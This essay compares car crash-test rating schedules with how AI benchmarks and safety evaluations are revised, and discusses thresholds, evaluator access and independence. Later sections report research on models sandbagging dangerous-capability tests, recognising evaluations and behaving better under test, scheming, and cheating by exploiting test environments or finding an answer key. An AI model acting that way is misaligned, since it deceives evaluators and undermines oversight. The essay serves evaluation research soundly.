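Congress tried to speed up the programme with a 2015 law on vehicle safety information and the 2021 infrastructure law, which required a ten-year roadmap. The Department of Transportation's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* summarises the resulting plan for 2024 to 2033, which the agency completed in December 2024. The same decision made the automatic braking requirements stricter and added four technologies: blind spot warning, blind spot intervention, lane keeping assistance and automatic braking for pedestrians.

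NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* explains that the roadmap includes parts of a plan on which the agency had asked for comments in December 2015, nine years before the final decision. The agency asked for comments again in March 2022.

NHTSA's *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations* is a quarter-by-quarter chart of possible changes from 2024 to 2028. They include frontal tests with the THOR-50M dummy, which Euro NCAP introduced in 2020, and automatic braking for cyclists and motorcyclists. Because the title describes the updates only as "potential", the agency has room to postpone or drop them.

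NHTSA postponed the first changes within ten months. They were due for model year 2026, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked for a delay of at least a year. In September 2025, NHTSA moved them to model year 2027, sixteen model years after the last major upgrade.

The association had reasonable arguments. The pedestrian procedures were missing, and manufacturers had less than a year's notice to change their cars, buy test equipment and rearrange their testing. The agency also needed time to build databases and try out the new tests on 2025 models. But the agency rejected the idea that most cars should be able to pass from the start, because the programme is meant to inform buyers, not to set a legal minimum.

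NHTSA still gave credit to some of the manufacturers that had prepared for the original date. A 2026 model could receive a checkmark for any of the new driver assistance tests it passed. Euro NCAP gave no such credit when it lowered its minimum score for pedestrian impacts in 2020. NHTSA's approach is better for a schedule's credibility, because companies that prepare for the original date still benefit. NHTSA could not do the same for pedestrian crash protection, because manufacturers had lacked the information to test their cars properly.

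### Whether a published schedule binds the tester

Both car programmes moved dates they had already published. NHTSA postponed its first roadmap changes after an industry request, although the law required it to plan ahead. Euro NCAP had no such duty and also missed some of its dates, but it still carried out three large revisions between 2020 and 2026.

This suggests that requiring an agency to publish a plan is not enough to make it carry the plan out. It does not prove that legal duties are useless, because most of the American gap came before the 2021 law. The energy label rule is more specific: it sets percentages that trigger a review and a time limit for finishing it. But it gives the Commission discretion over whether to rescale and sets no penalty for missing the limit.

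Pressure on a tester to keep its dates has to come largely from those a delay would hurt. These include manufacturers that have already paid for a redesign, since a delay gives their competitors time to catch up. But an industry association also represents companies that are not ready, and in the American case it asked for more time. A tester can weaken the argument for delay by publishing its methods along with the date. If it still has to postpone, it can preserve credit for early compliance.

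Random tests depend less on promises made years ahead. In the model by Ederer and colleagues, the result is the same whether the employer commits to the odds of the draw beforehand or chooses them while the worker is deciding how to work, but the employer still has to honour the two announced pay formulas. For a car rating, the equivalent promises concern the subject, the method and the reward, because manufacturers rely on these when they decide to invest.

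## How AI evaluations are revised now

AI evaluators revise their tests more often than Euro NCAP does, and usually with less notice. Some have begun to plan new versions in advance, but many revisions follow a sudden rise in scores or the discovery of faulty questions.

Some evaluators, such as the ARC Prize Foundation and the research institute Epoch AI, work mainly for the public. They publish scores for models from competing developers, much as Euro NCAP does for cars. Developers also test their own models. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. Governments test models to assess the risks they pose, and the United Kingdom does this through its AI Security Institute.

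Developers can also use a test made for public comparison when making safety decisions. A faulty question may then do more harm than misranking two models.

### How long the tests last

The table shows how quickly the best scores rose on four public tests. Terminal-Bench tests work done through a computer's command line. Its last figure in the table comes from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2025), a page that also lists later results.

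| Test | Early best score | Later best score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% in 2020 | 98.5% by June 2026 | about six years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% in July 2025 | 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% in March 2026 | 62.7% in September 2026 | under six months |
| Terminal-Bench | 34% in summer 2026 (version 3.0) | 71% in late 2026 (version 4.1) | a few months |

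The three newer tests in the table went from difficult to more than half solved in less than 18 months, which is half of Euro NCAP's three-year revision cycle. New AI models also come out much faster than new cars. ARC Prize's *Results* page has entries from July to November 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

A test can be saturated among the best models and still separate the others. In the latest ARC-AGI-3 results, GPT-6.2 scored 100% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09%, but Meta's Muse Spark Open scored only 0.42%. ARC-AGI-1 tells the top models apart less well, since ten of them have the same score, 98.5%.

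### ARC Prize's successive versions

The researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The puzzles stayed difficult for AI until 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began to reason through problems step by step before answering.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, keeping the format but making the puzzles harder, so people needed about 300 seconds for each instead of 30. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that 1,455 teams entered that year's competition and the best scored 24%. Commercial models improved faster. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with co-founder Mike Knoop, the models of November and December 2025 saturated ARC-AGI-2, less than a year after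 its release.

The scores may have risen partly because models had trained on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that a developer could have a model generate millions of puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions. The foundation suspected that something like this had happened, perhaps unintentionally, because a Google model used the test's numbering of colours though the prompt didn't include it.

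ARC-AGI-3 makes this kind of preparation harder. It consists of simple games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder, and many of their mechanics do not appear in the public set. Unlike Euro NCAP in its range tests, ARC Prize hides part of the range itself. That would be unfair to a manufacturer that needs years to redesign a car, but it is reasonable for a test of how well a system copes with something new.

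To score each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions people need by the number the model needs and squares the result. If people need 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25%. ARC Prize stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so a completed level scores roughly 4% or more. A model that completed most levels slowly would therefore have scored above 1%, so the models that scored below 1% at launch must have completed very few.

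ARC Prize gave some notice of ARC-AGI-3. It ran a preview competition in July and August 2025, eight months before the launch on 25 March 2026, and used the results to improve the design. It also announced that 2026 would be the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 competition. High scores made a replacement necessary, but developers knew what kind of test was coming.

They did not know how the test conditions would change after the launch. A model takes the test through a harness, the software that passes it each game screen and returns its actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI reran the test with settings that kept the reasoning and summarised older material, and claimed a better result than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus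 5* (2026) gives that model's score under the official conditions as 30.2%. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings kept the comparison fair.

In September ARC Prize began to publish results from both kinds of harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the new model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one adapted to the provider's own features. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the 0.5% from March. Publishing both was a good solution because it took the developer's objection seriously and kept scores comparable over time. But the main results page shows only one ARC-AGI-3 figure for each model and does not state the harness, so readers can easily compare scores from different harnesses without realizing it.

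TBPN Digest reports a limit of $10,000 per official run, set to stop developers from buying a higher score with more computing. But the published runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. ARC Prize may have changed this limit too, or the summary may have simplified it.

### Revisions forced by faulty questions

Epoch AI had less control over when it revised FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. The hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%). GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%.

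On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. It planned to have people check the flagged problems and then publish corrected scores. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) dates the new version to 12 June. Epoch AI had corrected 12 problems and removed seven.

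These changes affected 19 of the 48 problems. If all 19 were unsolvable before the changes, the highest possible score on the old version was 60%. The real limit was probably higher, since some may have been solvable despite their errors. But the rise from 38% to 97.6% reflects a better test as well as better models.

FrontierMath is also like Euro NCAP in that a company whose products it tests has helped pay for it. OpenAI funded the collection and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, we would expect it to do better on the problems OpenAI could see. With so few problems, however, the difference could be due to chance.

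Epoch AI has since introduced a much harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to write a proof that the computer program Lean can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. The test has no answer key that could be wrong, because nobody knew the answers, but a person could still make a mistake when translating a question into Lean.

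Faulty questions also led OpenAI to withdraw its support for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, in February 2026. OpenAI had published the test in August 2024 as a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked. Each task gives a model a real problem from an open-source software project, and automated tests check the model's solution.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. Many of the automated tests rejected correct solutions because they required the code to be written in one particular way.

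OpenAI recommended a different version, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its support for this version as well. Developers who had followed OpenAI's recommendation had switched from one faulty test to another.

In the first audit, OpenAI checked only tasks that its model often failed. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject good solutions, but it will miss tests that accept bad ones. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since tests that reject good solutions make its models look worse than they are. But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page supports OpenAI's conclusion, labeling the benchmark "Flawed" after a separate review.

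Euro NCAP has made similar mistakes, such as using a side impact dummy with oversensitive ribs. More checking before publication might have prevented the faults in FrontierMath or SWE-bench, but advance planning would not have. A schedule would have to leave room for urgent corrections, and evaluators would have to label these clearly so that users do not mistake them for planned tightening.

### METR's measuring limit

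METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reports a model's result as a length of time, called its time horizon. It records how long skilled people take on various tasks, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The scale has no maximum score, but METR needs enough long tasks to measure a capable model.

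The first version of METR's time-horizon test appeared in March 2025 with 170 tasks. METR released a second version in January 2026, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also changed or removed tasks with confusing instructions or incorrect scoring, and some that models could easily cheat on. It then recalculated the time horizons of 14 models so that users could compare old and new models on the same tasks. Euro NCAP cannot easily rescore old cars in this way, because it would have to crash them again.

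In May 2026, just over three months after the revision, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that even the new tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons, so it could not tell whether a new model was slightly or far above 16 hours.

This matters to forecasters as well as people comparing models, because both use the measurements. *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses the January revision to estimate that time horizons are growing tenfold each year, and treats this as evidence that very capable AI could arrive soon. If METR cannot measure the newest models, such forecasts have to rely on older ones.

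METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it updates the results periodically and may skip some models because it has limited capacity. It does not promise a date for each update. Better models make the next revision more urgent but also harder to produce, because writing tasks that take people several days, and paying people to complete them, is likely to be slow and expensive.

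### Continuous revision at Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench's organisers have started to replace individual tasks instead of waiting for a whole new test. Version 2.0 appeared in November 2025. According to Terminal-Bench's *News* page, the organisers asked the public on 5 March 2026 to contribute tasks to version 3.0, which came out that summer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on the previous version and 33.8% on the new one. Its lead over the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 to 12.7 percentage points. Euro NCAP's tightening is supposed to have the same effect, but this revision took only a few months.

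Version 4.0 came out by the end of August. Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks and repaired 19. Of the eight, two had become too easy, two had solutions available online, and the other four had faults or led models to refuse.

Terminal-Bench's trigger for removing an easy task is saturation, which means that every model in the latest generation, including the smaller, cheaper ones, solves it in five out of five attempts. This condition is strict. If the latest generation has six models and each solves a task 90% of the time, the chance that all six succeed in all five attempts is only about 4%, so the task would probably stay. Unlike the energy label's trigger, this one depends on the weakest models, so it may keep many tasks that no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

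Users can tell from the version numbers which results they can still compare. If the first number changes, evaluators have to run the models again. If the second changes, they only need to rescore the existing results, and if the third changes, the old scores remain valid. Buyers comparing Euro NCAP's stars can use only the year of the rating.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

A high score on a dangerous capability evaluation is a reason for concern. If a test of hacking skills becomes too easy, developers can no longer use it to show that a model is harmless. Faulty tasks instead make a model look safer than it is.

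Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that solves 80% of a set of tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken and reject correct solutions, even a model with all the necessary skills can score no more than 70%, so it would never reach the threshold. Making the test harder without lowering the threshold would also make the safeguards less likely to apply. For cars, by contrast, a harder test with the same threshold always demands more of the manufacturer.

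This problem can affect safety decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described software engineering skills as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for models that act on their own. OpenAI itself decided to remove the Medium level from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, keeping only High and Critical, and to stop using SWE-bench Verified ten months later.

The UK AI Security Institute tests companies' models as an outside body. For cyberattacks it uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI system attempts a multi-step attack. The institute counts the completed steps, so it learns something even if the attack fails. Once models complete a range, the range shows only a minimum level of skill, as METR's tasks do at 16 hours, and the institute needs a harder one. The institute has good reason to keep the details of its ranges private, because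 developers could train on them. A harder range does not change what a developer has promised to do about the result, because the institute does not set the thresholds for those promises.

Developers can also change their promises. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy without this pledge, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

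One argument for such exceptions is that a careful company that stops alone may only lose ground to a less careful one. But the exceptions also make a promise weakest under intense competition, when the public most needs it. Euro NCAP lowered its minimum for pedestrian impacts in 2020, but that requirement applied to other companies' products, whereas an AI developer that relaxes its framework changes a requirement for itself.

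The law only slightly limits developers' freedom to change their own thresholds. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The public may therefore learn of a lower threshold after it has taken effect, whereas Euro NCAP usually publishes its thresholds before they apply.

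### Plans published in advance

ARC Prize has the most ambitious plan for new tests. According to TBPN Digest, it had started work on a fourth version by March 2026 and planned a fifth. It intended to release one a year for the next two years if progress warranted it, but did not commit to dates. After GPT-6 Astra's result in September, ARC Prize said it was considering two subjects, how well AI can improve itself and how well it can innovate without a fixed goal. AI developers learn about as much from this as car manufacturers do from an early Euro NCAP consultation.

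Terminal-Bench publishes more detailed plans, but for a shorter period. The notes to version 3.0 link to a public roadmap and list changes for the next major release, including tasks for new capabilities and different time limits. Anyone can follow the proposed repairs and suggest others. These plans resemble the work on a Euro NCAP protocol more than one of its roadmaps, because they cover the next few releases rather than the next several years.

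MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps the most regular cycle. It publishes results for its main MLPerf tests twice a year, with deadlines for submissions, and changes the tests between rounds. Many of the companies that submit results are members of MLCommons, which makes it easier to agree on a timetable. The cycle shows that competing technology companies can keep to regular dates. But MLPerf measures how fast computers can train and run AI models, not what the models can do, and its cycle gives developers no notice of how a test of capabilities will become harder.

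The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models combines a date with a trigger. Developers that sign its safety chapter must assess their own safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe that a framework is no longer adequate. This duty covers only the developer's framework and does not require anyone to publish harder tests. The EU's AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage reviews of the code itself, particularly as new standards emerge, but sets no date for them.

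Government institutes have published even less that a developer could plan around. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda describes the risks the institute intends to study. It resembles the strategic goals in Euro NCAP's first roadmap, but unlike the roadmap, it does not give the years in which new tests are due.

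## What a published roadmap for AI evaluators would require

An AI evaluator that copied Euro NCAP would announce new tests, and the results it expected from developers, some time before using them. The case for doing so rests on four assumptions:

- Developers get enough notice to act on, and the test stays useful for longer than the notice period.
- Preparing for the test makes AI systems safer.
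- Progress is predictable enough for the evaluator to set levels in advance.
- The evaluator is independent, has access to the systems it tests and has some influence over buyers or regulators.

These assumptions are all less plausible for AI than for cars. They are least plausible for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and more plausible for tests of safeguards, such as tests of whether a system refuses to help with a crime.

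### How much notice developers need

AI evaluators cannot give the two to four years' notice that Euro NCAP gave car manufacturers for most changes. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 passed 60% within six months of its launch, so a test announced two years ahead could be too easy by the time it started.

AI developers also need less notice than carmakers, because they can add filters and monitoring to a finished model. For example, OpenAI paused internal use of one long-running model after incidents and rebuilt the safeguards around it. ARC Prize published scores for four successive versions of GPT between July and November 2026, so six months' notice would have given OpenAI several chances to respond.

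The evaluator is more likely to run out of time. ARC Prize took eight months to go from a public preview of ARC-AGI-3 to its launch, and the best models then solved most of it in less time than that. Tests of behaviour can also become less useful because, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. An evaluator could therefore announce a subject once, but might have to rebuild the test environments for every generation.

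### Preparing for tests of safeguards

Manufacturers preparing for a crash test often fitted equipment that also helped in other crashes. AI safeguards built to pass a test can likewise help outside it. OpenAI turned failures from real use into tests, and reports that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour after release. This is a company's account of its own product, but the method is sensible because the tests started from real incidents.

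In November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, then compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them. But all six respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

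A public ranking could still be useful despite such a gap, since it mainly has to put the models in the right order. But a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs to know how often it will fail in use, and this test gave a poor estimate of that. The comparison is rough, because the researchers could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

Developers can also get a better safety score by making a system refuse too much. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives a model one point for refusing a harmful request, half a point for an evasive answer and none for complying. A model that refused everything would get full marks. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of AI agents that work in companies, avoids this by also measuring whether the agent finishes its work. At the third of its three levels, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 0.99 for safety, but Astra scored 0.72 for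 completion and Sol 0.80.

An evaluator could require a minimum for both, as Euro NCAP does for the main areas of its rating.

### Preparing for tests of dangerous capabilities

A car manufacturer wants a high score in every Euro NCAP test. In a dangerous capability evaluation, an AI developer may want a low one, because a high score can mean expensive safeguards or a delayed release. The developer could lower the score honestly by leaving dangerous material out of the model's training data, but it could also train the model to do badly on the kind of question the developer expects, without removing the ability.

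A model can also underperform without its developer intending it, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers the possibility that a person could instruct a model to do badly in a dangerous capability evaluation, or that the model could do so on its own. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to aim for a particular accuracy in a general knowledge exam. The models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were also more prone to underperform in this way. Because the models were told to do this, the experiment doesn't show that they underperform unprompted.

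Psychologists can catch people who fake poor results by looking for scores below chance. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a much lower score suggests that the person knew the right answers and avoided them. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), however, small models told to underperform did not avoid the right answers, so this check would have missed them.

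Even an ordinary fall in a score then becomes hard to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2, thezvi notes that results on some biological tests had become slightly worse and worries about sandbagging, but the fall could just as well be chance. Announcing the exact test content in a roadmap could therefore do more harm than good. The public needs to know what a developer has promised to do if a model proves dangerous, which does not require telling the developer which tasks will reveal the danger.

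### Evidence that models recognise tests

A language model can behave differently in a test without anyone intending it, whereas a household appliance does so only if someone has built it to.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and decreased when they added such reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests.

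Vishwarupe and colleagues also summarise research by Anthropic on what happens inside a model. The model's internal activity suggested that it recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and 16% of a test of destructive coding. The figure was under 1% in real conversations. A model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is in a test even if the model is not conscious.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models read records of tests and of real use and judge which was which. It measured how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026)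 reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

But a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the question while working, or may not change its behaviour if it does. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in their written reasoning less than 5% of the time in every condition. This is reassuring only if models write down that they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used the internal activity of six open models to partly distinguish tests from real use, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it had recognised a test.

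Evidence on how behaviour changes is thinner. The table shows three comparisons.

| Source | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SayDo* (2026) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in hazardous robot tasks, with and without signs in its reasoning that it suspected a test | Unsafe in 24% of cases with such signs and 39% without |
| peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* | Claude Fable 5.2 in a task that invites cheating, with and without a line stating that it was a test of behaviour | Cheated in 7% of runs with the line and 34% without |
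| Infobae | Six OpenAI models, in a test about warnings and in similar real use | Respected warnings less often in the test |

The robot result does not prove that suspicion made DeepSeek more careful, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may also have looked most like tests. The second comparison is better evidence of a cause because only one line of text differed, though its author stresses that it was a quick experiment in a single environment. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated about as often with the line (53% of runs) as without it (57%).

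The OpenAI result is the opposite, perhaps because the models often mistook the test's purpose. They mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that it concerned warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it tested whether they would resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the latter case, they presumably ignored the warning as a trick.

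An evaluator therefore cannot subtract a fixed amount from every score. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the limit is 10%. If recognising the tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model passes even though it schemes 25% of the time in real use.

An evaluator has to report runs that look like tests separately from runs that look like real use, because a combined average can hide a difference between them. If half the runs are of each kind, a model that behaves safely in every test-like run and in none of the others averages 50%, and so does a model that behaves safely half the time in both kinds. Running the same test more often will not expose the difference.

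Anthropic has begun to measure how often recognising a test influences a model's choices. Using the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, its investigators found signs of this influence in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that readers cannot tell from this figure whether the influence made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

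### How cheating can decide a result

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used prohibited methods. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
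|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

If a roadmap required stronger safeguards above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below the limit under one rule for scoring cheating and above it under the other two. An evaluator would have to choose the rule before seeing the results. Counting cheating as failure makes sense in a ranking, because the model did not do the task as intended. It is less suitable for a dangerous capability evaluation, where getting around restrictions may be part of the danger.

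Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a similar case from March 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web research test it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Its score no longer measured what the test was designed to measure, although the model did show considerable research skill. Keeping test items unpublished helps prevent such cheating only if the evaluator also keeps them out of the model's reach.

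### Setting levels before the results are known

Euro NCAP sets its thresholds from recent test results and projections. An AI evaluator that did the same would also benefit from short notice, because AI improves so fast that small errors in a projection grow quickly. Suppose the evaluator expects time horizons to grow tenfold a year, as one analysis of METR's data estimated, but they grow only fivefold. Its two-year forecast would be four times too high (100-fold growth instead of 25-fold), while its six-month forecast would be only about 1.4 times too high.

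For safeguards, the evaluator can set a fixed standard instead of forecasting. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) describes an early five-grade rating. MLCommons gave the best grade only to systems with at most 0.1% unsafe answers. The other four grades compared a system with the safest public models of limited size.

Those four grades automatically become harder to earn as the comparison models improve. If the comparison models give unsafe answers 2% of the time, a system at 2.2% is about average and gets the middle grade. If they improve to 1%, the same system has more than twice their rate and drops a grade. The evaluator doesn't have to predict anything, but the developer cannot know in advance what rate it will need for a given grade. Standards would also fall if the whole industry became less careful. A fixed standard announced in advance is better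 on both counts, provided that the test remains realistic.

Even a good revision may leave the best systems with full marks. *AIR-BENCH Live* updates the requests in a 2024 test. The average score of 14 models fell by 0.06 points and DeepSeek V3.2's fell by 0.20, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept their perfect scores. If those two models refuse equally well in real use, they have met the target and the evaluator should work on something else. If they don't, the evaluator needs a different kind of test, because harder wording alone did not reveal their failures.

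### Proposals for crash-test ratings of AI

Frazier (2023), in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, has already used the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars in the United States, as a model for AI benchmarking. Frazier argued that without an independent auditing body, regulators would always lag behind.

The most direct attempt so far began in May 2026, when the American non-profit Common Sense Media (2026) launched a Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute plans to set standards, test the AI products that children use most and publish the results. It will also give developers open-source tests to run on their own models. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) puts its annual budget at $20 million.

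Some commentators doubt that the comparison works. Gruber (2026) quotes a Euronews report that the institute had not yet said what a crash test for a chatbot would look like. KVIA carried a similar objection that ranking the safety of AI tools will probably be much harder than judging how a car responds in a crash, because the tools are complex and have many uses.

The institute has since described its method in Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. Testers imitate the way young people use a product, in single questions and longer conversations, and also run standard industry tests. This answers the complaint that there is no test, but only partly answers the one about complexity. A frontal crash test also covers just a small part of what can happen on the road, yet Euro NCAP's ratings were useful long before its tests included bicycles or software. On the same basis,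 it seems feasible to rate safety for one group of users and a few defined dangers, but not to give a single safety grade for everything a general-purpose model can do.

Supporters also cite the record of car ratings. Tech Policy Press' *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* credits the American insurers' institute with informing buyers and spurring manufacturers to build safer cars. There is good evidence from Europe that highly rated cars protect people better, but much weaker evidence on how much of the improvement the ratings caused.

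Other proposals concern developers instead of products. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares companies' safety practices. Its reviewers found that the companies' safety frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) contains a prototype report with four grades, the lowest of which means the assessors did not get enough access to judge the system. Such a grade is useful for a voluntary rating because a developer that refuses access gets a visible result instead of none.

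Developers have made proposals too. OpenAI published a plan for regulation, and eight days later Anthropic proposed government testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* objected that OpenAI's plan specified the legal structure, above all how federal law would override state law, in far more detail than the measuring methods, thresholds and assessors it depended on. A published roadmap would supply some of the missing detail, but somebody would still have to develop the measuring methods.

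### Access and independence

Euro NCAP can buy a car from a dealer and test it without asking the manufacturer. An AI evaluator can do the same with a public chatbot, but not with a model that the developer uses only internally. For METR's June 2026 evaluation, OpenAI provided access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a "railfree" version, neither of which an ordinary customer could have bought.

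In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, so METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

Anthropic gave METR more freedom in October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, for example, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

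These arrangements improve evaluators' access more than their independence, because the developers choose their evaluators and can change the terms. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

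A rating can be credible even when the industry helps fund it. Car manufacturers sponsor many of Euro NCAP's tests, and Common Sense Media accepts money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Common Sense Media excludes its funders' current employees from the institute's advisory board and claims full control over what it publishes. Euro NCAP is also protected by its members, which manufacturers do not control. An AI evaluator could look for similar backing from insurers, consumer groups or large business customers.

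### Whether audit duties could supply the missing influence

AI evaluators do not yet have the leverage that Euro NCAP gets from fleet owners and other buyers, so a law might have to provide it.

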